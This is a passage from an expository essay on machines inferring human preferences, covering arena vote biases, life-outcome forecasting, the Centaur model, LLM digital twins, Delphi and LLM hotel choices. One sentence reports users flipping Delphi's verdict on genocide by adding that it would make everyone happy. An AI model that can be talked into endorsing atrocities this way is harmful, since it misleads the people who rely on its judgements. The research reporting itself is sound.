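Shared variation in voters' judgements would produce multipliers of this size. Suppose half of the random variation in how people judge two sibling models affects both equally, while unrelated models share none. The shared half cancels out when the siblings are compared, so the variance of their difference halves and k becomes √2, or about 1.41. Bakshi and colleagues also found that k was higher when two models' answers had similar wording and formatting, and that similar meaning made less difference. But they can't rule out another explanation, that voters disagree about qualities the siblings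 share.

The multiplier for versions depends on how the researchers treat ties, which make up 44 per cent of votes between two versions of the same model and 35 per cent of votes between unrelated models. The 2025 data contain a thirteenth as many votes, too few to establish each multiplier separately, although together the multipliers again depart from the Bradley–Terry model.

The error hardly affects the leaderboard. About 89 per cent of votes are between unrelated models, and correcting for relatedness left the order almost unchanged, with no two siblings changing places. On votes not used in the fitting, the uncorrected scores made the log-odds between relatives about 9 per cent too close to even, which would turn a true win rate of 61 per cent into a prediction of about 60. Adding four to six parameters roughly halved the error. But when the researchers set the correction using older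 votes and applied it to newer models, they couldn't establish that it improved the predicted win rates.

Developers have more reason to care, because they often want to know whether a new version beats the old one. Based on the scores, a preview version of Yi-Large had a 55 per cent chance of beating Yi-Large itself, but it won 65 per cent of the 229 votes between them. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 votes between two versions would give a win rate accurate to within about 3 points, whereas votes against other models would leave an error of 2.5 points, however many were collected.

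These results seem to fit the modelling view, that the errors are small and regular, better than its critics' view that preferences are unstable. The votes show that a single score can't reproduce all the odds. But voters always saw two answers, so the votes can't show whether adding a third would change those odds, as a decoy experiment could.

Bakshi and colleagues leave open whether reward models have the same fault. Arena scores a model across many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt, so an error that comes from pooling prompts might not carry over. It could, though, because developers often ask raters to compare two answers from the same chatbot, which are near-copies. In a public set of human ratings of summaries, such pairs had a k of 1.17, but the effect didn't appear in the training portion alone.

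### Language models as choosers

Language models also show context effects, so developers who use them in place of human raters don't avoid the problem. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) found similarity, attraction, compromise and repulsion effects in several GPT models, though the pattern differed somewhat from people's. The models were also sensitive to context when asked for suggestions or lists of pros and cons, which is how people more often use them.

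Bakshi and colleagues asked four inexpensive models to choose between two or three chatbot answers at a time, and collected 138,400 judgements. Suppose a model is choosing between answer A and an unrelated answer T. Adding a near-copy of A should take votes mainly from A, as a blue bus takes passengers mainly from a red one. Adding the near-copy raised the log-odds of T over A by 0.10 on average compared with adding an unrelated answer, enough to turn an even split into about 52.5 to 47.5.

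Much of this shift could come from pooling different prompts. If A and its near-copy both do well on coding questions and badly on poems, they will compete mostly on the coding questions, and the overall odds will change even if every judgement obeys Luce's axiom. When the researchers compared odds within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03, which could be chance, although two of the four judges still showed a clear effect.

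### Measuring the effect in working systems

Researchers lack records of what people choose when a working system varies its menus at random. A travel site could randomly add or remove one hotel and record every option on the screen, including those nobody picked, along with their order and whether they appeared as numbers or pictures. Ordinary logs are a poor substitute because a recommender system selects each menu to suit the person who sees it, so people who see many cheap hotels may already prefer them.

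An experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 51 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a shift from 50 to 60 per cent would take fewer than 400 in each group. Frederick and colleagues' 19 experiments had between 68 and 681 participants each, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in wine sales.

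With random menus of several sizes, researchers could use Seshadri and colleagues' method to estimate how options raise or lower each other's appeal. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network for the same purpose, designed to let researchers control the context effects it can represent. For chatbots, developers would need to show some raters two answers to a prompt and other raters the same two plus a third. They would need many raters for each prompt to compare the odds of choosing one of the original two answers over the other without pooling prompts. Repeating some menus with the same raters would help separate the effect of the third answer from ordinary inconsistency.

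## Whether poor forecasts of lives reflect the world or the data

A machine that helps decide who should get a loan, extra tutoring or a visit from a social worker has to predict how people's lives will go. Social scientists have tested such predictions on detailed records of real families, because philosophical arguments that lives can't be forecast don't show how well forecasters do in practice. The forecasts have mostly been poor, and researchers disagree about whether this is because lives are unpredictable or because the data leave out what matters.

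### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge. The challenge used data from a study that has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned parents, teachers and children, tested the children's vocabulary and visited their homes. By the time the children were nine, the study had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

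The organisers asked researchers to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken job training. Researchers built their models using the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored the predictions on the other families. In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries.

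The organisers measured accuracy with R², the share of variation in an outcome that a forecast accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

The best entries were only slightly better than a model with four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, when the child was nine. Many entries did worse than this model.

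The teams used different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. They also tended to fail on the same families, such as those with a child whose grades were unusually high or low. Averaging the teams' predictions hardly helped. With these data, then, the choice of method made little difference, but other outcomes might have been easier to predict.

### From six outcomes to 484

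In the preprint *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) looked for outcomes that are easier to predict. They used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 from more than 15,000 variables collected up to age nine. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models, chose the best one using one part of the data, and scored it on another, because the best of thousands of models may have done well partly by chance.

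The median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The researchers also built a model for each outcome using only the variable most closely related to it. The chosen model's median gain over this one-variable model was 0.01.

The table shows a few of the results.

| Outcome when the child was 15 | R² of chosen model | R² of one-variable model |
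|---|---|---|
| Carer is married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Carer's religious faith guides daily life | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Carer's satisfaction with life | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Carer went hungry because food cost too much | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Eviction | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Days a week the child eats fast food | 0.03 | 0.04 |

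Even the large gain in accuracy for height needed only one more variable. The one-variable model used the child's sex, and adding the child's height at nine made that model about as accurate as the chosen model.

The carers' faith was easier to predict than most outcomes, as one would expect if people tend to keep their religious values. Although everyone needs food, it was much harder to predict which families would go without it.

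Outcomes about parents were generally easier to predict than outcomes about children, with medians of 0.11 and 0.02 respectively. Scores that combined several questions were somewhat easier to predict than single answers, probably because chance variations in the answers partly cancel out.

### What the numbers mean for one family

R² is based on squared errors, so it can make a forecast look more useful than it is. The typical size of an error is

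typical error = √(1 − R²) × typical error from guessing the average.

An R² of 0.03 reduces the typical error by only 1.5 per cent. An R² of 0.2, about the best in the Challenge, reduces it by 11 per cent, and an R² of 0.53 reduces it by 31 per cent. The model for household income, which was among the ten most predictable outcomes, had an R² of 0.53. If guessing the average income for every household were typically wrong by $60,000 (an invented figure), that model would still typically be wrong by about $41,000.

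A weak forecast can still be useful for groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 carers go hungry, and a model with an R² of 0.06 sorts the carers into a high-risk fifth and a lower-risk group containing the rest. If its estimates of risk are correct on average, about 25 per cent of the high-risk group will go hungry, compared with 6 per cent of the others. That could help a charity decide where to open a food bank. But if the charity helped only the 200 high-risk carers, it would miss about half of those who went hungry, and about 150 of the people it helped would have had enough to eat anyway.

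Social scientists can be right about averages and still predict individuals badly. Researchers had published more than 750 journal articles using the Fragile Families data by the time of the Challenge. Such an article can correctly report that children from richer homes get better grades on average, even if grades vary enormously among children from equally rich homes.

Cantrell and colleagues point out that they have so far used only 2,121 families, half of the sample, and plan to repeat the analysis on the other half. They also note that they applied standard methods automatically, and that someone working on a single outcome might do better. However, on the five outcomes that were also in the Challenge, their models did about as well as the winning entries. They haven't tested newer methods, such as language models and large models already trained on many other tables of data.

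The models also predicted six years ahead, whereas social services often predict weeks or months ahead, which should be easier. But the test was too easy in another respect, because all the children were born at about the same time, so the models never had to predict the lives of a later generation in changed conditions.

### Error from missing facts and error from learning

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) examine why the Challenge's forecasts of school grades failed in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*. They use a standard result in statistics:

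average squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error occurs because people who look identical in the data can have different outcomes. A model has to make the same prediction for all of them, and the best prediction is their average outcome. Learning error is the squared difference between the model's prediction and that average.

Suppose three children have identical records and get grade averages of 2, 3 and 4, on a scale from 1 to 4. A model predicts 2.5 for each. Its squared errors are 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, which average about 0.92. If it had predicted the children's average of 3, the squared errors would have been 1, 0 and 1, which average about 0.67. So about 0.67 of the model's error is irreducible error and the other 0.25 is learning error.

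Adding families to the data reduces only the learning error. Adding facts about each family can reduce the irreducible error, but it may increase the learning error because the model has more to learn from the same number of families. With 1,000 variables, a model that considers each variable and each pair of variables must estimate 500,500 quantities, while the Challenge provided 2,121 families for training.

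To find out what the data had missed, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included children whose grades were far above or below the prediction of the Challenge's best model. The main interviewer didn't know the child's actual or predicted grades. Four cases show different ways in which the forecast could fail:

- Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died after the period the data covered. She began fighting at school and eventually dropped out.
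- Charles reported an average of 1.75, when the model had predicted 3.15. He attended school online and had spent that term in the basement, playing video games. His mother then made him work upstairs again, and he says he got As in later years.
- Lola had an average of 3.75, above the prediction of 3.04. Her mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour looked after her before school, and her grandparents' address got her into a better school. The survey hadn't recorded this help.
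- Hennessey had an average of 1.25, far below the prediction of 2.71. At nine she had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the most distant answer available. In the interview she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

A better survey could have recorded Lola's helpers and given Hennessey a more suitable answer to choose, but no survey of nine-year-olds could have recorded a later death or a term in the basement. Lundberg and colleagues also didn't find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts overall, and each family seemed to need a different question.

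These explanations rely on hindsight. Some children lose a father and still do well at school, so a forecaster who knew about the death might have been wrong in the other direction. The interviews also can't show how much of the error came from later events and how much from gaps in the survey.

### Whether anyone can show that a life is unpredictable

Lundberg and colleagues call an error irreducible if no model could remove it using the given data. A survey with better questions would have removed some of that error. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2025) object that people can easily mistake this kind of error for a permanent limit. They distinguish between error due to a lack of knowledge and error due to true randomness, which no amount of knowledge could remove.

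A forecast can be wrong for lack of knowledge if the model uses the wrong formula, the data omit or mismeasure relevant facts, or researchers measure the outcome badly. Charles's single bad term, for example, was a poor measure of how he was doing at school. An average over several years would probably have been closer to the prediction for him.

Forecasters observe only the total error. To find out how much of it is random, they would have to remove every other source of error, and they could never be sure that they had. Yan and Rahal conclude that nobody can show that an outcome is unpredictable in itself, only that it is hard to predict with particular data and methods.

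Yan and Rahal are right that the Challenge doesn't prove that grades or evictions are random. But their argument doesn't show that better data will make these outcomes predictable, and they accept that the random part may be large. Whether the errors come from randomness or from poor data makes no difference to a family that a machine misjudges this year, because the machine can use only the data it has.

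Yan and Rahal are hopeful about new kinds of data, and say recent methods are beginning to allow high accuracy. One of their examples is life2vec, which Germans Savcisens and colleagues published in 2024. It treats a person's life as a sequence of recorded events, such as jobs and house moves, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. Savcisens and colleagues trained it on Danish population registers, which are government records on everyone in the country. If the Challenge failed because it had too few families, forecasts based on such registers should be much better.

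### Predicting births from a survey and from registers

*Births are difficult to predict*, a preprint by Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), compares how well registers and a survey predict who will have a child. In a 2024 competition, 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to try to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. They began with a survey about health, personality, relationships and plans for children. Some teams then used registers covering the whole population, including people's incomes, jobs, homes, relatives and neighbours, in many cases since the 1990s.

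| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes available for training | 987 | about 4 million |
| Share of new parents whom the best model identified | 66% | 64% |
| Share of its predicted parents who had a child | 91% | 55% |
| F1 score | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages, and 1 is perfect. For the registers it is

2 × 0.64 × 0.55 ÷ (0.64 + 0.55) = 0.59.

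A well-established type of model that combines many decision trees won both parts of the competition. On the registers, a fine-tuned version of life2vec and a language model given people's records as text both scored 0.57. The language model was small and dated from 2024, and strict security rules limited the computing time, so newer models might do better. Data on more people would probably not have helped much, because the best register model improved very little once it had about 100,000 people to learn from.

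The gap between the survey model's F1 score of 0.76 and the register model's 0.59 exaggerates the survey's advantage. In the survey sample, 22 per cent of people had a child, compared with 15 per cent in the registers, and it is easier to get a high F1 score when the outcome is more common. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted the survey data to match the registers, the survey model scored 0.63, with a margin of error that included 0.59. But when they tested both models on the same people, the survey model's predictions were still more accurate.

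Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have children and when. A model that used only this information scored 0.64 on the original survey data, and only 38 per cent of the survey entries beat it. When the researchers retrained two of the strongest survey models without people's intentions, accuracy dropped substantially, even though the survey data had more than 30,000 variables.

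### How much of the error is chance

Births are unusual because researchers can estimate some of the randomness directly. Even a healthy couple who want a child can't know which month they will conceive. Sivak and colleagues used medical research to simulate this in three steps:

1. They took the ages, relationships and intentions of real people from the survey.
2. They assumed that everyone with a partner who wanted a child within three years tried continuously. The simulation then decided by chance when each person conceived and whether the pregnancy ended in a birth. Nobody else had a child, except for some couples whose contraception failed.
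3. They trained a model on the simulated people's ages, relationships and intentions. Since nothing else affected the births except chance, the model's remaining errors came from chance.

For the survey, the simulated model scored 0.94 if contraceptive failure caused 1 per cent of births and 0.86 if it caused 17 per cent, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned. The best real model scored 0.76. Chance in reproduction could therefore account for roughly a quarter to three-fifths of the gap between that model and a perfect score. Missing data, imperfect methods and other kinds of chance, such as meeting a partner, would account for the rest.

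The true limit could be lower, because the simulated people never split up or changed their minds. It could also be higher if genetic or medical data can partly explain why some couples conceive sooner than others. The paper, whose many authors include Yan and Rahal, acknowledges that some of what it treats as chance may be a lack of knowledge.

### What records can show about wants

Even a perfect forecast of births would be an unreliable guide to who wants children. A couple who try for three years without conceiving have no birth on record, just like a couple who never wanted a child. A birth after failed contraception is recorded the same way as a planned one. A machine that treated births as evidence of what people want would misjudge both the infertile couple and the couple whose contraception failed, much as the hospital algorithm that predicted costs misjudged patients' needs.

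Intentions are closer to what people want, but they don't fully determine what happens. Of 337 partnered women who said they didn't expect another child, 12 had one within three years. Their contraception may have failed, or they may have changed their minds, and the birth records don't show which.

Registers can still add information. For people with both kinds of data, Sivak and colleagues added the register model's predictions to the survey model as an extra variable, and its score rose from 0.63 to 0.68. People know their own plans, but a register may contain more about the circumstances that affect whether they carry them out.

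Asking people about their intentions is probably more useful for predicting births than for predicting who will need food or housing, because many people plan when to have children but hardly anyone plans to go hungry or lose their home.

Past behaviour is probably a better guide when people repeat it often and the forecast covers a short time. Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions to be more accurate over very short periods, such as a day, or when an earlier measure of an outcome predicts the later one well. A delivery app that predicts tonight's supper from a year of orders has both advantages, but even accurate predictions wouldn't show what the customer values.

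## Whether predicting people's answers shows what they want

It should be easier to predict which box someone will tick in a survey than whether she will be evicted within six years. Some researchers and companies use language models to predict survey answers. If a model could answer any question as a particular woman would, a machine could use those answers to work out what she wants. That would work only if the model had learned something about her, and a high accuracy score can be poor evidence that it has.

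### Centaur

The most impressive results come from Centaur, a language model described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. The experiments ranged from gambling games to memory tests and covered about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. For the training data, they wrote out each participant's session as plain text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and every choice.

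The researchers kept back 10 per cent of the participants for testing. For each choice, Centaur read the session up to that point, including the person's earlier choices, and gave each option a probability. Its average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of 64 per cent to the option the person chose, while the specialised models gave 57 per cent. Centaur did better in all but one experiment.

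Centaur had already trained on these experiments with other participants, so Binz and colleagues also tested it on altered and new ones. In one game from the training data, people choose between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then between two aliens who may have treasure. When magic carpets replaced the spaceships, Centaur still beat the specialised model by 60 per cent to 54. It also did well on a gambling game with three options, although it had trained only on games with two options or more than three. Its training data included no experiments on logical reasoning, but on questions from a law school admission test it typically gave people's answers a probability of 19 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for Llama without the extra training.

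Centaur could also play by itself. In one gambling game, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and it explored uncertain options about as much as they did.

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a tool for developing theories of the mind, and don't claim that it shows what people value. But an optimist could argue that because Centaur predicts choices in situations it wasn't trained on, it must have learned something general about how people choose, which might include what they are trying to achieve.

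### Predictions without the instructions

What a participant is trying to achieve depends largely on her instructions, so a model that relied on her aims should do badly without them. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had fitted people's behaviour best. In one of them, participants had to learn which kinds of tree grow best in two gardens. Liu and Ding changed the text that Centaur received in three ways:

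- They removed the instructions but left the record of each round. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, J being one of the keys a participant could press. Centaur again beat the specialised models on all four tasks, which it could not have done by obeying the order.
- They removed everything except the keys the person had pressed. Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks.

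Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as whether someone tends to repeat her last answer. The instruction to answer J is weak evidence for this, because the record could show people pressing other keys, and a sensible human forecaster might have ignored the instruction too. Centaur also did better with the original instructions than with any of the altered texts, so it must have made some use of them. The result with only the list of key presses is stronger evidence. The list contains nothing about trees, points or anything else a person might have wanted, yet with it Centaur beat models that psychologists had built for the purpose on two tasks.

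In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Orr, Cranford and colleagues argue that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition. A theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering an event better the longer ago it happened. They think Centaur's method rules out very little, because the same training would fit almost any data with regular patterns. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's choices in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy, and an artificial agent's with only 35 per cent. But this shows only that training on people made Centaur better at predicting people. Training it on the artificial agent might have reversed the result.

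Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, warn against the "ascription fallacy", the assumption that a machine with human-like outputs produces them in a human-like way. They compared Centaur with what psychologists think people do in the spaceship game. Centaur keeps earlier events available, as people do, but without the narrow limits of human memory. It doesn't adjust its parameters after each reward, and it has no explicit procedure for working out where each spaceship will probably go. They also tested five other language models that lacked Centaur's training but were given information about the game, and report that some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. They had to estimate those models' probabilities from repeated answers, and they caution that the results aren't directly comparable.

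In other tests, Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

Most of these objections matter only when a machine has to serve people, not just predict their answers. To serve a person, it has to separate her aims from her habits and mistakes, but Centaur's probabilities combine all three. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that even perfect predictions would not separate them.

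### Twins of 1,052 people

Centaur mostly predicts a person's next choice from her earlier choices in the same experiment. A digital twin is a language model that receives data about one person and answers new questions as that person would. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues made twins of 1,052 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. They had the twins answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, and compared the answers with the people's own.

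People don't always repeat their own answers, so Park and colleagues divided the twins' accuracy by the accuracy with which people matched their own earlier answers. On this measure, the twins scored 85 per cent.

Olivier Toubia and colleagues got a similar result with a public dataset, Twin-2K-500, which contains 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, report that these twins were 71.7 per cent accurate on questions held back for testing. People matched their own earlier answers about 82 per cent of the time, so the relative accuracy was

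71.7 ÷ 81.8 = 0.88.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, point out that Park and colleagues' data are not public, so outsiders can't check how far the interviews had already covered the survey's questions. A relative accuracy of 85 or 88 per cent is also hard to interpret without knowing how well a model would do with no information about the person.

### A twin that always gives the average answer

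Suppose ten people rate, from 1 to 7, how much it matters to them not to eat animals. Their answers are 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. A lazy twin answers 4 for everyone, which is the average. Its errors average 0.8 points on a scale that spans 6, so by the usual measure

accuracy = 1 − 0.8 ÷ 6 = 0.87.

If people's answers two weeks later matched their first answers with an accuracy of 0.90, the lazy twin's relative accuracy would be 96 per cent. But the twin gives the same answer for someone who hardly minds eating animals as for someone who minds a great deal.

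Suppose another twin answers one point too high for everyone. Its accuracy is only 0.83, although it ranks all ten people correctly and subtracting 1 from each answer would make it perfect. Correlation would reveal the difference between the twins, because the second twin's answers have a correlation of 1 with the people's. The lazy twin's answers never vary, so their correlation is undefined, and researchers usually count it as 0.

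However, the correlation has to be calculated across people. Park and colleagues reported high correlations, but calculated them across questions, separately for each person. Suppose the average answers to three questions are 2, 4 and 6, and one woman answers 3, 4 and 7. The lazy twin always gives the average answer, yet its answers correlate with hers at 0.96, because almost everyone gives the third question a higher number than the first.

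Matching the average and spread of a whole population's answers doesn't show what each person thinks either. Wang and colleagues observe that shuffling a set of twins' answers at random among the people they represent would leave both unchanged but remove all information about who thinks what.

### What tests of real twins found

Peng and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, including whether people would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The twins, running on the language model GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. The researchers also tried giving the model less information.

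| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, with answers picked at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, with answers from the language model | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and income | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

With the 500 answers, accuracy was only 0.014 higher than with no information about the person, and the improvement over the demographic facts could be chance. The answers improved the correlation more, so the twins had picked up something specific to the individual. But a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to an R² of 0.04 at best, about as low as for evictions in the Fragile Families Challenge. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did little better, and the highest correlation in any version was 0.23. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1, perhaps because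 Centaur's underlying model is weaker.

On one question, about feeling a lack of control, the full data raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the improvement in the twins' predictions.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to those of a model given no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so a machine that relied on them would probably misjudge some groups more than others.

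Other studies have found the same pull towards the typical person. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a Dutch survey in which the same people answer questions year after year. GPT-5.4 gave exactly the person's answer 47.8 per cent of the time with no personal information, and 53.1 per cent of the time with a profile of the person and her most relevant earlier answers. The same information brought the model's overall spread of answers 42 per cent closer to the real one. The personas were most accurate on questions that most people answer alike, and least accurate for people with rare patterns of answers.

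Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, asked four language models to use people's Facebook posts to fill in personality questionnaires. The posts didn't consistently improve the results. The models did better for people with middling scores, and their predictions for people with extreme scores often stayed near the middle.

These results don't rule out better twins. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), twins predicted people's personalities better when given answers closely related to personality, and those answers worked nearly as well as the full set. So the relevance of the data may matter more than the amount. But on reasoning and decision tasks, the correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, even though accuracy was between 67.8 and 72.0 per cent.

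### When a twin corrects the person

Twins also tend to be more rational and better informed than the people they represent. Zhang and Ma tested whether twins showed 16 effects found in the original sample, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number when estimating how many countries Africa has. The twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of them, depending on the language model. Twins based on one model gave the correct number of countries, 54, in 99.95 per cent of cases. Peng and colleagues' twins did not show the attraction or compromise effects either.

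If context effects are mistakes, a twin without a person's biases could be a better guide to what she values than her own choices are. But the twin's corrections come from the language model, not from her own reflection, and they can remove her convictions along with her mistakes.

Omission bias, one of the 16 effects, is the tendency to prefer a harm that results from doing nothing to a smaller harm that results from acting. In a scenario about a vaccine, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse it, but twins based on five of the models gave that answer in only 0.2 to 9.4 per cent of cases. Psychologists count the refusals as a bias, but some of the people who refuse may sincerely believe that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and their twins' answers would then misrepresent a moral belief.

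### Predicting moral verdicts

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021, was an early attempt to predict moral judgements directly. Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations. A user typed in an action and Delphi returned a short verdict. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong. In tests, human raters agreed with more than 90 per cent of its verdicts.

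Users soon found that they could reverse some of Delphi's verdicts, even on genocide, by adding that the action would make everybody happy. Better training might fix such cases. Zeerak Talat and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). Delphi had learned what a particular group of raters tended to say about short descriptions, but it presented the result as a verdict on what is right. It also couldn't explain itself or answer for its advice as a person could. Jiang and colleagues replied that they meant Delphi to describe people's moral judgements, not to give moral advice. Even as a description, it was limited because it gave every user the same verdict, whatever that user believed.

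More recent language models can discuss both sides of a dilemma, but their verdicts can still depend on how the question is worded. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Nino Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios and asked each question in several forms. Most models chose the commonsense action in clear cases, but some changed their answers when the question took a different form.

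Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder report in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025) that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas. Such a model may answer no when a man asks whether he should report a colleague's fraud, and no again when he asks whether he should keep quiet about it, so its advice depends on how he words the question. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did, the reverse of what Zhang and Ma found with the vaccine. The two studies used different models, and Zhang and Ma asked theirs to imitate particular people, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. The models in both studies are less capable than the strongest of late 2026.

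A verdict that changes with the wording can't reliably reflect anyone's values. People's moral answers also vary, as in the repeated kidney decisions, but a machine that relies on a language model's verdicts would add the model's inconsistencies to the person's own.

### Choosing a hotel room for someone

A travel assistant that books rooms has to act on its estimate of what the traveller wants. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, gave language models 240 choices between two hotel rooms that differed in price and six other features. They fitted a choice model of the kind that underlies Bradley–Terry, then calculated the monetary value of each feature. For example, if a harbour view adds 0.5 to a room's utility and every extra HK$100 subtracts 0.1, the view is worth HK$500.

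The table compares the models' implied values, in Hong Kong dollars, with those of real guests in a 2015 study of a Hong Kong hotel.

| Feature | Guests | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 241 |
| Each higher floor | 22 | 8 | 11 | 18 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 721 |
| Free beer and wine in the minibar | 226 | 325 | 304 | 68 |
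| Use of a smartphone | 164 | 1,287 | 377 | 12 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 378 |

Gemini had the smallest average error, about HK$231 per feature, compared with HK$410 for GPT-4o and HK$738 for Llama. All three models would have booked too many rooms with club access and too few with a view. Yet the fitted formula explained Gemini's choices very well, so a machine can choose consistently by values that aren't the traveller's.

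Reusens and colleagues suspected that the models overvalued the club because its description was long. When they deleted the part about breakfast and evening cocktails, Llama's value for the club fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. They warn that hotels could exploit this by describing some features at greater length. But the shorter description also left out facts, and human guests might pay less for a club if they didn't know it served breakfast. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the length while keeping the facts the same.

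Information about the traveller often made the predictions worse. When the prompt described a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, although real leisure travellers would pay an average of HK$411 for the club. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini valued the club at HK$14,162. Real business travellers valued it at HK$513, and the most expensive room cost only HK$3,200. Gemini's figure is so high partly because the calculation divides by the effect of price on the choice, which is tiny for someone who isn't paying. Even so, Gemini exaggerated the behaviour of both types of traveller.

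Examples of past choices worked better in one case, when the models saw three in which the traveller had taken the cheaper room. Their values then came closest to the guests'. That may only be because the models spend too much by default, so any push towards cheaper rooms brings them nearer the average. The guests' values are also averages from one hotel more than ten years ago, and smartphones on loan are probably worth less now. A model that matched every average could still misjudge whether a particular traveller cares about the view.

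### What a test of knowing someone's values would need

A fair test would begin with people whose answers differ from the average, since a model can score well on everyone else by guessing the average answer. It would compare each person's twin with a model given only her age, income and other demographic facts, and measure how well the twin predicts where her answers differ from those of demographically similar people.

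It would also include cases where her values and habits lead to different answers. Researchers could ask a twin of the woman with the delivery app which rules she would set for her orders in a calmer moment, and compare its answer with hers. They could reword each question without changing the facts, which should not change the answer, and then change a fact that bears on her reasons. For example, if chicken soup became cheaper than lentil soup, only the one who is saving money of the two customers who always order lentil soup should switch.

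People may accept a description of their values that isn't theirs, just as Wu's participants accepted most of the swapped answers, so asking them whether a twin's description is correct is not enough. A stricter method would show each person two descriptions, one from her own twin and one from the twin of someone with a similar background, and ask which is hers. If the twins had captured nothing specific to each person, people would pick their own about half the time. Among 100 people, chance alone would produce 60 or more correct picks less than 3 per cent of the time.

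Passing this test would be little evidence that a model can identify what people need, because even a perfect twin would repeat a person's wrong answers about her own undiagnosed illness.

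## Whether asking people and staying uncertain corrects the errors

A machine can do a lot of harm if it treats its first estimate of what someone wants as final. The computer scientists Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues propose that a machine should start out uncertain about a person's aims and learn them by watching and asking her.

### The assistance game

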